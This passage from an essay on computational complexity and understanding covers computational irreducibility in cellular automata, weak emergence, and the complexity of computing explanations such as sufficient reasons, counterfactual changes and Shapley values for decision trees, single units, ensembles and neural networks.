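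The length of the shortest explanation is also separate from the difficulty of finding one. The number 8,051 is not prime because it equals 83 × 97. For a number with a thousand digits, an explanation of this kind would still fit on a page, but it might take far too long to find. A long explanation can also be easy to find. Suppose a lamp is on whenever an odd number of its switches are up. Flipping any switch changes whether the lamp is on, so the lamp is guaranteed to stay on only if every switch is held in place. An explanation that lists the switches needed to keep it on must therefore list all of them, yet the rule about odd numbers takes one line. The length of the shortest explanation thus depends on what kinds of explanation are allowed. A standard measure of length is Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that does a given job, regardless of how long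 it runs.

### Two of Hills's abilities as computational problems

Beisbart thinks scientists can neither infer the outcome of a slightly different set-up nor find a set-up that gives a slightly different outcome. Each task can be interpreted as a computational problem, though Beisbart does not make this claim or mention complexity classes. He thinks both tasks are extremely demanding for similar reasons.

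The forward problem is to find a model's outcome for a changed set-up. Running the model once more solves it. In the lamp example, this is the question in P, since the owner only has to flip the switches and follow the signals again.

Given a model, its current set-up, a target outcome and a number k, the backward problem is to decide whether changing at most k items in the set-up would produce the target. If each item has only a few options, the problem is in NP, because one run is enough to check a proposed change. It is also NP-hard, because it has an NP-complete problem as a special case. When every switch starts down, the target is the lit lamp, and all n switches may be changed, the backward problem is to decide whether any setting turns the lamp on, which is NP-complete.

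The same holds for neural networks. A neuron that computes max(0, x + y − 1) works as an "and" gate, because it gives 1 if the inputs x and y are both 1, and 0 if either is 0. The other gates are easy to build too. An algorithm that solved the backward problem quickly for every network would therefore do the same for every lamp. One proof by Adolfi and colleagues uses gates of this kind, which Barceló and colleagues described in 2020.

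In general, the backward problem remains hard even when only a few changes are allowed. This restriction matters because understanding is supposed to require only slightly different cases. As an example, suppose every guest at the party has a switch, and the lamp is on when at least k switches are up and no two of them belong to strangers. Starting with every switch down, k changes can turn the lamp on exactly when some k guests all know each other. The backward problem is therefore W[1]-hard when parameterized by the number of changes.

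The time a single run takes also matters. If a model has 100 settings with two options each, there are 166,750 ways to change one, two or three of them. A network that classifies a thousand images per second could try them all in under three minutes. Trying them one at a time in HadCM3, with each run simulating 400 years, would take about 3,900 years at the Bristol group's speed. If up to ten changes are allowed, the network would also need more than 600 years.

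These results concern the worst case over all models, so they do not show that it is hard to produce a result of 0.32 metres with HadCM3. If the simulated sea level rose steadily with one parameter, a modeller could halve the range of that parameter's possible values after each run. Ten runs, or about twelve weeks, would narrow the range to roughly a thousandth of its original size.

The translation also leaves out part of what Hills and Beisbart mean. Hills asks for the right explanation of the new outcome, whereas any change that produces the outcome solves the backward problem. Beisbart does not think a scientist has the forward ability if she needs a resource-intensive rerun every time. His version of that ability is closer to predicting the outcome without a rerun, which may be much harder than the forward problem.

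Beisbart also thinks the two abilities include knowing which parts of the model matter to the outcome. This leads to the question of whether the outcome stays the same under every possible change to a given group of items, which is a coNP question. One altered run can show that the group matters, but confirming that it doesn't may take a run for every combination of changes.

### Who is affected by hardness?

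Surveyability depends on who is checking, and a fast enough checker could survey almost any run. Speed helps much less with an exponential search, where a checker a billion times as fast could handle only about 30 more switches in the same time. Hardness therefore comes close to the agent-independent kind of opacity that Alvarado describes. Even the demon that Boge and Grünke imagine would be subject to it, unless the demon's speed were unlimited.

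Adolfi and colleagues accordingly say that their results hold for all interpretability methods, whether people or machines carry them out. Curtis-Trudel agrees that limits on computation apply to people who follow rules as well as to computers, but only if we idealise both. For example, the halting problem is unsolvable only for machines with unlimited memory. If a machine's memory is finite, we can find out whether it halts by running it until it either stops or returns to an earlier state, which means it will repeat itself forever. He thinks the idealisation is justified because the limit on people's memory is an accident of the world they live in, whereas the theorem concerns what their basic operations can achieve. Hardness results idealise in a similar way. They describe how the work grows as models get larger without limit, so they do not directly establish how hard it is to answer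 a question about a particular network.

### Has anyone defined opacity this way?

There appears to be no standard definition of opacity in terms of complexity classes. Computer scientists do have hardness results for opacity in another sense, in which a system is opaque if an outsider who watches it can never be sure of a secret about its behaviour. Engineers usually want their systems to have this property. *Opacity in Discrete Event Systems* (2026) reports that problems about this kind of opacity are PSPACE-hard for finite-state automata, which are simple machines with a fixed number of states. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

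The closest idea in the debate about networks may be Cao and Yamins's view, as reported by Adolfi and colleagues, that an explanation is something people can query efficiently. By this standard, a complete list of a network's weights explains little if nobody can use it to answer questions in a reasonable time. Adolfi and colleagues prove how hard particular explanatory queries are, but they do not turn this idea into a definition of opacity.

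## Can the result of a computation be known or explained without running it?

Some computations may have no shortcut like the formula for adding the whole numbers up to a million. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can predict its outcome "except by going through almost as many steps of computation" as the process takes. He contrasts this with the orbit of an idealised planet, where a formula gives the position at any future time. Anyone can write a program that does several steps of a process at once, but Wolfram does not count this as a real shortcut, because the combined rule is more complicated and may save no work.

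Wolfram expects irreducibility to be common. He believes that almost any system whose behaviour is not obviously simple can carry out any computation that a computer can, so a person's methods of prediction are no more powerful than the system itself. He supports this conjecture mainly with experiments on very small programs.

### Two rules for a row of cells

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update at the same time, according to a rule based on the states of each cell and its neighbours. Wolfram's simplest automata are single rows of black and white cells. A cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of the cells to its left and right. A rule assigns black or white to each of the eight possible colourings of these three cells, so there are 2⁸, or 256, rules. Here are two of them, with 1 for black and 0 for white.

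| Left, centre and right cells now | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre cell next, rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Centre cell next, rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The eight results form a binary number, which gives each rule its name.

Under rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. Starting from a single black cell, the first few rows are 1, 101, 10001 and 1010101, with 1 for black and 0 for white. Every second cell is white. The others follow Pascal's triangle, in which each number is the sum of the two above it, with black for odd numbers and white for even ones. After t steps, the kth of these cells, counting from 0 at the left edge, is therefore black if and only if the binomial coefficient C(t,k), the number of ways to choose k things out of t, is odd.

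Suppose someone wants to know the colour of the cell with k = 8 after 1,000 steps, which is 984 places to the left of the starting cell. Drawing the whole pattern would mean filling in about a million cells. Instead, she can use the fact that C(1000,8) is the coefficient of x⁸ in (1 + x)¹⁰⁰⁰. Modulo 2, (1 + x)² = 1 + 2x + x² is just 1 + x², and repeated squaring gives 1 + x⁴, 1 + x⁸ and so on. Since 1000 = 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8,

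(1 + x)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≡ (1 + x⁵¹²)(1 + x²⁵⁶)(1 + x¹²⁸)(1 + x⁶⁴)(1 + x³²)(1 + x⁸) (mod 2)

The only way to get x⁸ from this product is to take x⁸ from the last factor and 1 from each of the others, so C(1000,8) is odd and the cell is black. In general, C(t,k) is odd exactly when t has a 1 in every binary place where k has one. In binary, 1000 is 1111101000 and 8 is 1000, so the condition holds. The condition fails for k = 4, so that cell is white. Wolfram notes that for nested patterns like this one, about 20 steps can replace a million, because a million has 20 binary digits.

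The formula can also be used to work out how a different starting row would have changed the result. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, list rule 90 among the additive rules, for which the effects of different starting cells simply combine. The product above has 2⁶ terms, so changing the colour of any one starting cell changes exactly 64 cells in row 1,000, whatever the colours of the other starting cells. Someone who knows the formula can list all 64 without rerunning the computation.

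From a random starting row, rule 90 produces a pattern that looks random. *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi 2022) even uses the rule as an example of the random-looking class of automata, which, according to the paper, Wolfram says have no shortcuts. But rule 90 is reducible, so looking complicated is evidently not enough to make a process irreducible.

### What the proof about rule 110 rules out

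Rule 110 is almost as simple. A white cell turns black if its right neighbour is black, and a black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black (Cook 2009, *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*). Small patterns travel across a regular background and change when they collide. Cook proved that these collisions can imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, so rule 110 can carry out any computation.

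Cook's proof uses an intermediate system, called a cyclic tag system, which works on a string of 0s and 1s. At each step, the system deletes the first symbol and moves to the next word in a fixed, repeating list. If the deleted symbol was a 1, it adds that word to the end of the string. The starting row for rule 110 has the string in the middle, with one pattern repeating forever to its left and another to its right. Cook's method of turning a Turing machine into a cyclic tag system was exponentially slow. In *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* (2006), Neary and Woods found a method that takes only polynomial time.

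Their result means that one can translate any problem in P into a starting row, run rule 110 for a polynomial number of steps and read off the answer. Predicting t steps of rule 110 is therefore at least as hard as every problem in P. It is also in P itself, because one can run the automaton, and meeting both conditions makes it P-complete. This assumes that the input contains t marks rather than the digits of t, so that t steps are polynomial in the size of the input.

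P-completeness mainly concerns how much parallel computers can speed up a computation. According to *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete*, simulating t steps of a one-dimensional automaton takes about t² operations on one processor, or about t rounds if many processors share the work. Problems in the class NC need far fewer rounds, here at most a fixed power of log t. *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (Neary and Woods, 2011) concludes that such a speed-up is impossible for rule 110 unless P = NC, which most theorists think is false.

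Rule 110 also cannot have a shortcut like rule 90's that works for every starting row, and this does not depend on any unproved assumption. Such a shortcut would take time polynomial in the number of digits of t, so someone could set up rule 110 to work on a problem that provably takes exponential time and use the shortcut to get the answer in polynomial time, which is impossible.

Smaller shortcuts are possible even when prediction is P-complete. *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) describes automata designed to imitate a Turing machine slowly, for example by taking n² steps to do n steps of the machine's work. Predicting them is still P-complete, but when the starting row encodes the machine, one can replace a million steps of the automaton with a thousand steps of the machine. Universality therefore doesn't imply that one must simulate each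 step "without shortcuts", which is what *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) concludes from the universality of rule 110.

The proof also covers all starting rows together, so it does not show whether there is a shortcut for one particular row, such as a single black cell. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) argues that complexity classes do not capture irreducibility for this reason. If both the starting row and the number of steps are fixed, a program that has stored the answer can print it immediately, so the question makes sense only if the number of steps can vary.

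Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, call a function f irreducible if, roughly, nobody can compute f(n) without computing something very close to f(1), f(2) and so on up to f(n − 1). They prove that if f is irreducible, no method can be faster than the simulation. Neary and Woods's result does not show that rule 110 meets this definition.

### Knowing all the rules of the Game of Life

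Beisbart uses Conway's Game of Life as an example of a simple rule with puzzling outcomes. The game uses a two-dimensional grid in which each cell has eight neighbours. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are.

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau 1997) discusses the R pentomino, a pattern of five connected living cells. It expands irregularly, throwing off debris, and nobody can see from the rules whether it will grow forever. It settles down after 1,103 steps and then fits into an area of 51 by 109 cells, apart from some small patterns that fly away. Like Beisbart's super-scientist Susan, a person who has checked every step may not know what would have happened if one of the five cells had started somewhere else.

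Other patterns are easy to understand once someone has noticed them. A glider is a pattern of five living cells that returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. Anyone who knows this cycle can predict, without calculating each step, that the glider will be 1,000 cells further along after 4,000 steps if nothing gets in its way.

Gliders can also act as signals, and Conway proved that suitable arrangements of them can work as a universal computer. As Bedau explains, no algorithm can therefore tell for every starting pattern whether it will eventually settle down. The game is not easy to predict even when living cells never die, because patterns can still form logic circuits, as Griffeath and Moore show in *Life Without Death is P-complete*.

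### Emergence as the lack of a shortcut

Philosophers call a property of a whole system emergent if it depends on the parts but also seems independent of them. Bedau wanted a definition that did not give the whole mysterious powers over its parts. He calls a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if it can be derived from the system's starting conditions and small-scale rules, but only by simulation. His example is the limited growth of the R pentomino, a pattern in the Game of Life. The definition is meant to describe the system rather than human limitations, so even a version of Laplace's demon would have to simulate, though much faster.

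Huneman (2006), in *Emergence made ontological?*, similarly defines emergence as the incompressibility of a simulation and argues that this makes emergence objective. He also expects interesting emergent systems to have stable regularities at a larger scale. In *Determinism, predictability and open-ended evolution* (2012), he distinguishes objective unpredictability from the predictions scientists can still make at the emergent level, often by comparing simulations with different parameters.

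Showing that a particular case meets these definitions is hard. Bedau says of the R pentomino that, as far as anyone knows, all we can do is let it run. That is evidence that nobody has found a shortcut, but his definition requires that none exist. Rule 90 has a shortcut, yet it would have looked just as emergent to someone who did not know about binomial coefficients.

### Does prediction have to be exact?

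Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that a system could still be predictable even if someone proved it irreducible. He considers several interpretations of Wolfram's idea and finds that each rules out only prediction that works in every case, over unlimited time, or with perfect accuracy and precision. The halting problem, for example, shows that no single algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts, but different algorithms might decide this for many of the programs people care about.

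Ordinary predictions vary in quality, and a forecast that is far from perfect is still a prediction. The Brier score measures forecast quality by adding up the squared differences between the probability given to each possible outcome and what happened, then averaging over the forecasts. A perfect forecaster scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. Tabatabaei Ghomi imagines two forecasters who are each right about rain on six days out of ten. One is always 60% confident and scores 0.48, and the other is always 90% confident and scores 0.66.

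He thinks this leaves Bedau and Huneman with a dilemma. If emergence means that nobody can predict a system perfectly without running it, every natural system is emergent, because no real prediction is perfect. If it means that people cannot predict the system well enough for some purpose, irreducibility no longer guarantees emergence, and whether a system is emergent depends on that purpose.

The first half of the dilemma is more convincing for nature than for computations. Scientists can never predict exactly where a real pendulum will be, but the formula for rule 90 gives the exact colour of every cell. Exact prediction without simulation is therefore possible for some computations and may be impossible for others, so the distinction is not trivial.

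Tabatabaei Ghomi's argument about time is also less persuasive. He points out that two algorithms can have the same rate of growth while one runs faster, so the faster one can predict the slower one's result. But a program that does the same work in half the time has not avoided the work, and Wolfram's phrase "almost as many steps" already allows for a modest saving. Tabatabaei Ghomi leaves out the "almost" when he quotes it.

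His best evidence comes from coarse-graining, which means replacing groups of cells with single cells and ignoring some of the detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for ways to do this that produce a simplified automaton whose history exactly matches the simplified history of the original. They succeeded for 240 of the 256 rules. For rule 146, they divided the cells into groups of three and called a group black only if all three cells were black. Rule 146 produces patterns that look random, but its groups follow rule 128, under which a group is black at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are black now.

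Israeli and Goldenfeld's results for rule 110 are less encouraging. One of their coarse versions is rule 0, which turns everything white after one step. The simplification picks out a sequence of five cells that rule 110 can never produce and treats everything else as white, so it predicts only that this sequence will not appear after the start. Tabatabaei Ghomi cites it as evidence that irreducible automata become predictable, but it leaves out nearly everything that rule 110 does. Israeli and Goldenfeld's other simplifications of rule 110 keep its complicated long-term behaviour.

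Asking a less precise question does not always make it answerable in general. Suppose someone builds a computer in the Game of Life that starts producing an endless stream of gliders if its program ever stops. No algorithm can determine, for every such program, whether the number of living cells will grow forever, even though that is a very coarse question. This fits Tabatabaei Ghomi's point about handling every case.

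Successful coarse predictions may still depend on earlier runs. Bedau describes a statistical law giving the probability that a random Game of Life pattern will soon produce a glider. People can find that probability by watching many runs and then use it for new patterns without running them. Schmickl (2022), in *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, found that simple large-scale models could predict emergent properties of the Game of Life after he fitted them to simulation data. A model built up from the small-scale rules failed significantly.

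### Explaining without the details

A coarse regularity can explain an outcome even if there is no exact shortcut. Under rule 146, for example, a solid stretch of 300 black cells with white cells on either side disappears after 150 steps. Writing 1 for black and 0 for white, a cell is black at the next step only if it and its two neighbours form the pattern 111, 100 or 001. The cells at the two ends have the patterns 011 and 110, so they turn white, and the solid part shrinks by two cells at every step. No new solid stretch can form elsewhere, because three adjacent cells can all be black at the next step only if they and the cell on either side are already black.

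This explains why large black regions disappear, and a reader who follows it can say that a stretch of 400 black cells would take 200 steps to disappear. She has the abilities Hills requires for understanding why, at least for questions about solid stretches. She may still have no idea which of the scattered cells around them will be black at step 150, but she would understand why the solid stretches disappear even if someone proved that those details were irreducible.

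Schmickl's fitted models, like a barometer, can predict without explaining. We explain the regularity in rule 146 by seeing how the rule for single cells produces it.

Bedau himself warns that a derivation by simulation may be too detailed for anyone to survey, and that it can hide a simpler large-scale explanation. Climate scientists want to know why the average sea level rises in HadCM3, not why the water at each grid point has its exact temperature. Even if running the program were the only way to get the exact temperatures, there might still be a good explanation of the rise in average sea level, though researchers would have to find it.

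## How hard is it to compute an explanation of a single decision?

Computer scientists have to define an explanation precisely before they can measure how hard it is to find. For a single decision by a trained model, they often study three explanatory queries. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan application. The applicant could ask for the smallest sufficient reason, which is the smallest set of facts about her that guarantees a refusal whatever else the application contains. She could ask for the smallest change that would get her the loan, which is a version of the backward problem of finding a set-up that gives a different outcome. Or she could pick some of the facts, such as her age and income, and ask what share of all possible applications with those facts the model would refuse.

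### Five features and a threshold

The simplest network is a single neuron, also called a unit or perceptron, which answers 1 if the weighted sum of its features reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. For example, a unit with five yes-or-no features might answer 1 when

3a + 2b + 2c + d + e ≥ 5

For the input (1,1,1,0,0) the total is 7, so the unit answers 1.

Holding a and b at 1 guarantees this answer, because together they contribute 5 and no other feature can lower the total. The same is true of a and c. No single feature is enough, and b and c contribute only 4, so the smallest sufficient reasons are {a,b} and {a,c}. Someone who knows that {a,b} is a sufficient reason can say, without another run, that changing c, d or e would not change the answer. Being able to say this is part of what Hills and Beisbart require for understanding.

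The smallest change that alters the decision is to flip a, which lowers the total to 4. Flipping b alone leaves the total at 5, but flipping b and c together also changes the decision. Every sufficient reason must contain at least one feature from each set of features that can change the decision. Otherwise, the decision could change while every feature in the sufficient reason stayed fixed.

For the third query, a completion is any full input that agrees with the features someone has chosen to hold.

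| Features held at their actual values | Completions | Completions with the answer 1 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 32 | 16 | 50% |
| a | 16 | 13 | 81% |
| b, c | 8 | 7 | 88% |
| b, c, d | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| a, b | 8 | 8 | 100% |

Holding d as well as b and c lowers the share, because d is 0 in this input and therefore counts against the answer.

One way to find the smallest sufficient reason is to try every set of features and run the unit on every completion of each set. In each evaluation, a feature is either held, free with the value 0, or free with the value 1, so five features take 3⁵ = 243 evaluations. Twenty features take about 3.5 billion evaluations, which would take about 40 days at a thousand per second. For a black-and-white image of 784 pixels, the number of evaluations has 375 digits.

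*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) shows that a single unit does not need this search. The paper defines the importance of a feature as its weight if the feature is 1, and minus its weight if the feature is 0. In the example, the importances are 3, 2, 2, −1 and −1. To find a smallest sufficient reason, we hold features fixed, from most to least important, until no completion can change the answer. The lowest possible total is 0 with nothing held, 3 with a held, and 5 with a and b held, so two features are enough. To find the smallest change, we flip features in the same order until the answer changes. In the example, flipping a is enough.

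Sorting works because each feature affects the total separately. If a sufficient reason includes one feature but leaves out a more important one, swapping them cannot reduce the lowest possible total.

However, it does not help with counting completions. Suppose items weigh 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 kilograms and a bag holds 4. A selection of items fits in the bag exactly when the unit outputs 0, so 16 of the 32 selections fit. A fast method for counting the completions of any single unit would therefore also count the ways to pack any bag, which is a #P-complete problem.

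The difficulty arises only when the weights have many digits. If the weights are small whole numbers, a program can go through the features one at a time and keep a table of how many selections of features give each total weight. For 100 features with weights of up to 10, there are at most 1,001 totals, so the program needs only about 100,000 additions. Barceló and colleagues also point out that an efficient method can approximate the count for any single unit, whatever its weights.

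### Is any type of model easiest to explain?

Barceló and colleagues compare single units with free binary decision diagrams and multilayer neural networks. A free binary decision diagram is a flow chart of yes-or-no tests in which no path tests the same feature twice. Decision trees are a special case in which the branches never rejoin. Each neuron in the multilayer networks computes max(0, x), where x is the neuron's weighted sum.

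| Query | Decision diagram | Single unit | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can changing at most k features flip the decision? | P | P | NP-complete |
| How many completions have the answer 1? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

No query is easier for multilayer networks than for single units or decision diagrams. Between those two, finding the smallest sufficient reason is easier for a single unit, and counting completions is easier for a decision diagram.

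Counting inputs is easy in a decision diagram because each input follows exactly one path. An algorithm can start at the endpoints and work back to the first test, combining the counts from the two branches at each test. A similar calculation finds the smallest change to an input that would alter the decision.

A sufficient reason, by contrast, has to block every path to the opposite answer. The actual input differs from each of these paths on at least one tested feature, and fixing any such feature at its actual value blocks the path. Finding the smallest sufficient reason means choosing the fewest features that together block all the paths. This is a covering problem, like sending home the fewest party guests so that no two strangers remain together. Barceló and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even for decision trees.

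The tests on a patient's path through a decision tree guarantee the label, so they already give a doctor a sufficient reason for it. Only finding the shortest such reason is computationally hard.

A subset-minimal sufficient reason, in which every feature is necessary for the guarantee, is much easier to find. The method starts with all the features and removes each in turn if the guarantee holds without it. The result may not be the smallest sufficient reason. For a unit that outputs 1 when 4a + 2b + 2c ≥ 4, with all three features at 1, removing a first leaves {b,c}. Neither b nor c can then be removed, although {a} alone would also be sufficient.

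Barceló and colleagues tested the common belief that linear models and decision trees are easier to interpret than neural networks. They call one type of model more "c-interpretable" than another for a given query if the query is in a lower complexity class for the first type than for the second. By this standard the belief is mostly correct, but counting completions is in the same class for a single unit as for a multilayer network. They do not claim to have defined interpretability itself, which most researchers relate to people's subjective judgements.

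The main complexity classes they use do not distinguish shallow networks from deep ones, because all the queries are already hard for networks with a few layers. They therefore compare depths using parameterized complexity. Under an unproved assumption about logic circuits, they show that, when weights have limited precision, the smallest change to an input that changes the decision is harder to find in networks with 36 layers than in networks with 6.

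### How to turn a party into a network

The proof that finding the smallest change is NP-hard for networks uses a reduction from vertex cover, the host's problem. A simple version of the reduction needs only one hidden layer.

The network has a feature for each guest, which is 1 if the host sends that guest home and 0 if the guest stays. For every pair of strangers, with features x and y, it has a hidden neuron that computes

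max(0, 1 − x − y)

This neuron outputs 1 if both strangers stay and 0 otherwise. The network outputs 1 if every hidden neuron outputs 0, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the guests are Ann, Ben, Cat and Dan, and the pairs of strangers are Ann and Ben, Ben and Cat, and Cat and Dan. If everyone stays, all three hidden neurons give 1 and the network answers 0. Sending Ben home turns off two of the neurons, but the one for Cat and Dan still gives 1. Sending Cat home too turns off the third, and the answer changes to 1. No single departure does this, so the smallest change to the input (0,0,0,0) that flips the answer involves two features. Two is also the fewest guests the host can send home to separate every pair of strangers.

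The same construction works for any guest list and takes polynomial time, so finding the smallest change is at least as hard as the host's problem. Barceló and colleagues build their network from neurons that act as logic gates, which also lets them prove the other hardness results for networks.

They mention their focus on the worst case as a limitation and suggest looking for parameters that better describe how hard a model is to interpret in practice.

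### Models that vote

Shahaf Bassan of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem has co-authored much of the later work on these queries. Ensembles, such as random forests, combine the votes of several models. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) shows that ensembles of trees and ensembles of single units are as hard to explain as multilayer networks on all four queries in the table. They remain hard to explain even when the individual models are very small, if there are enough of them.

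Using fewer models makes explanation easier for ensembles of trees but not for ensembles of single units, where two units are enough to make it intractable. Suppose one unit outputs 1 when a weighted sum is at least T, another outputs 1 when the same sum is at most T, and the ensemble outputs 1 only if both do. The ensemble then outputs 1 only for inputs whose sum is exactly T. Deciding whether any numbers in a list add up to exactly T is a well-known NP-complete problem.

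In an ensemble of decision trees, each input reaches one endpoint in every tree. Three trees with 1,000 endpoints each have at most a billion combinations of endpoints, which a computer can go through. A hundred such trees have up to 10³⁰⁰ combinations, which is too many to go through.

In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) examine whether this growth can be avoided, considering 2,304 combinations of model, type of explanation and parameter. Their results suggest that the number of trees has to remain in the exponent, even for finding a subset-minimal sufficient reason. However, all the queries they study become fixed-parameter tractable if each tree also has few endpoints with one of the two labels. For example, each tree might have only a handful of endpoints labelled "refuse the loan", and any number labelled "approve".

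They also study lists of if-then rules, which seem at least as easy to read as trees. Suppose a bank approves every application that meets the conditions of at least one rule and refuses all others. An applicant's salary alone guarantees approval only if the rules together cover every application with that salary. Checking this resembles the coNP question of whether a lamp is on at every setting of its switches. For a single set of short rules, even finding a subset-minimal sufficient reason is coNP-hard, whereas for a single tree it takes polynomial time. The hardness depends on the number of rules, since the problem becomes fixed-parameter tractable when that number is the parameter.

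The smallest change can be much easier to find than a sufficient reason if the rules are short. Suppose instead that each rule has three conditions, and the bank refuses only applications that meet all the conditions of at least one rule. A refused applicant picks a rule that applies to her and considers the three ways to break it. If another rule still applies, she repeats the process. To find out whether four changes are enough, she has to consider at most 3⁴ = 81 possibilities, however many rules the bank has. The smallest change would be practical advice for her, but she would still not know which facts had made a refusal certain.

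### Scores for every feature

Many explanation tools give each feature a score instead of picking out a set of features. A common choice is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. For n features, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where S ranges over the sets of features that do not include i, and |S| is the number of features in S. Here v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep their actual values and the others vary at random. In other words, one imagines revealing the actual values one at a time, and the score is the average effect of revealing feature i over all the possible orders.

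For the unit with the threshold of 5, v(S) is the share of completions that give the answer 1. If every free feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the scores for the input (1,1,1,0,0) are about 0.367 for a, 0.117 each for b and c, and −0.05 each for d and e. They add up to 0.5, the difference between the unit's answer of 1 for this input and its average answer of 0.5. But a reader cannot tell from the scores that a and b together guarantee the answer.

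The threshold makes the scores harder to calculate. If the unit returned the total 3a + 2b + 2c + d + e, each feature's score would be its weight times the difference between its value and ½. The scores would be 1.5, 1, 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and calculating them wouldn't require considering sets of features. With the threshold, the effect of each feature depends on the others. The weight of a is one and a half times that of b, but its score is more than three times that of b.

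*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) finds the same difference in additive models, which apply a separate function to each feature and add up the results. Computing Shapley values often takes polynomial time when the model outputs the sum itself, but is #P-complete when the model compares the sum with a threshold to choose a label. For other models that choose a label, Bassan and colleagues report in their study of ensembles that computing exact Shapley values takes polynomial time for a decision tree but is #P-complete for a single unit and #P-hard for ensembles. All these results assume that the features vary independently.

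For an additive model, the difficulty of finding the smallest sufficient reason or the smallest change depends on the range of values its features can take. If each feature has only a few possible values, one can evaluate every function at all of them and then sort the features as one would for a single unit. This takes polynomial time even if the functions are neural networks. If the features can take a huge range of values, the problem still takes polynomial time for splines, which are smooth curves made from pieces of polynomials, but it becomes intractable for neural networks, because finding a network's lowest output can be hard even when it has only one input. Bassan and colleagues found this surprising because the range of values makes no such difference for decision trees, ensembles of trees or ordinary neural networks.

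### Reasons that hold most of the time

A sufficient reason has to cover every completion, including applications that no real person would submit, so it can be very long. Researchers therefore also look for sets of features that preserve the decision with a probability of at least δ. If δ is 85%, {b,c} is such a set for the example unit, because the decision stays the same in seven of its eight completions.

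Weakening the guarantee can make the search harder. The set {b,c,d} keeps the answer in only 75% of completions, so it fails the test although the smaller set {b,c} passes. The search can therefore no longer rule out all of a set's subsets when the set fails. Finding a subset-minimal reason of this kind is NP-hard even for a decision tree.

In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) treat sufficient reasons and changes, with or without probabilities, as versions of one problem: finding a smallest set of features S for which v(S) ≥ δ. For a sufficient reason, v(S) is the probability that the decision stays the same when the features in S keep their values. For a change, v(S) is the probability that the decision changes when the features in S vary.

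When v concerns one input, adding a feature to the set can lower v or raise it. Bassan and colleagues prove that adding a feature never lowers v if v is an average over all inputs. In the example, holding b and c preserves the unit's answer with an average probability of 64.1% over all 32 inputs. Holding d as well raises this average to 65.6%, even though it lowers the probability for the input (1,1,1,0,0).

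The averages also have properties that make searching easier. As the set grows, each extra feature adds less for changes (submodularity) and more for sufficient reasons (supermodularity). Bassan and colleagues use these properties to find subset-minimal sets in polynomial time for decision trees, and for any model, including a neural network, if they average over a fixed set of data. In that case they can also approximate the smallest set to within a constant factor. For a single decision, the corresponding problems remain NP-hard, and Bassan and colleagues prove that no efficient method can guarantee any bounded approximation.

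A bank could use these faster methods to find which features generally determine its decisions, but not which ones determined its decision to refuse a particular applicant. Averaging over a fixed dataset can also be misleading. If every applicant in the data has a different income, knowing the income identifies the applicant and therefore the decision. Income alone then passes the test, even if the model doesn't use it.

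### How long provable explanations take

Researchers have begun to compute sufficient reasons for real networks using verifiers, which are programs that try to prove that a network gives every input in a given region the same label.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a small network that has three features and two classes. For the input (0,1,1), the classes score 15 and 46, so the network chooses the second. To test whether the last two features are a sufficient reason, one holds them at 1, lets the first vary between 0 and 1, and calculates the lowest and highest possible value of each neuron, layer by layer. The first class's score then lies between 15 and 22 and the second's between 46 and 55. Because these ranges do not overlap, the label cannot change.

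For an image, the standard method starts with every pixel in the explanation and tries removing them one at a time, calling the verifier each time. To save work, Bassan and colleagues merge neurons that behave similarly. The smaller network gives ranges that are certain to include the original network's scores, so any sufficient reason for the smaller network is also one for the original. If the ranges are too wide to show whether a pixel can be removed, the researchers split some of the merged neurons and try again.

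They tested both approaches on networks that classify handwritten digits, small photographs and traffic signs, and compared them with Anchors, a popular method that tests random samples and does not prove that its explanations are correct. The times are per-image averages over 100 images.

| Images | Original network | With merged neurons | Anchors | Anchors explanations that were sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
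| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3.5 minutes | 2 minutes | 0.6 seconds | 25% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 31 minutes | 20 minutes | 1.2 seconds | 3% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 6.5 hours | 2.8 hours | 0.1 seconds | 17% |

The guarantee is weaker than that of a full sufficient reason because the free pixels may vary only within a limited distance of their original values. The explanations are subset-minimal but not necessarily the smallest possible. When the researchers stopped the search after 100 seconds, the explanations for handwritten digits still contained an average of 204 of the 784 pixels if the method merged neurons, and 409 if it did not. A person can look at 204 highlighted pixels but would find it hard to reason about them one by one.

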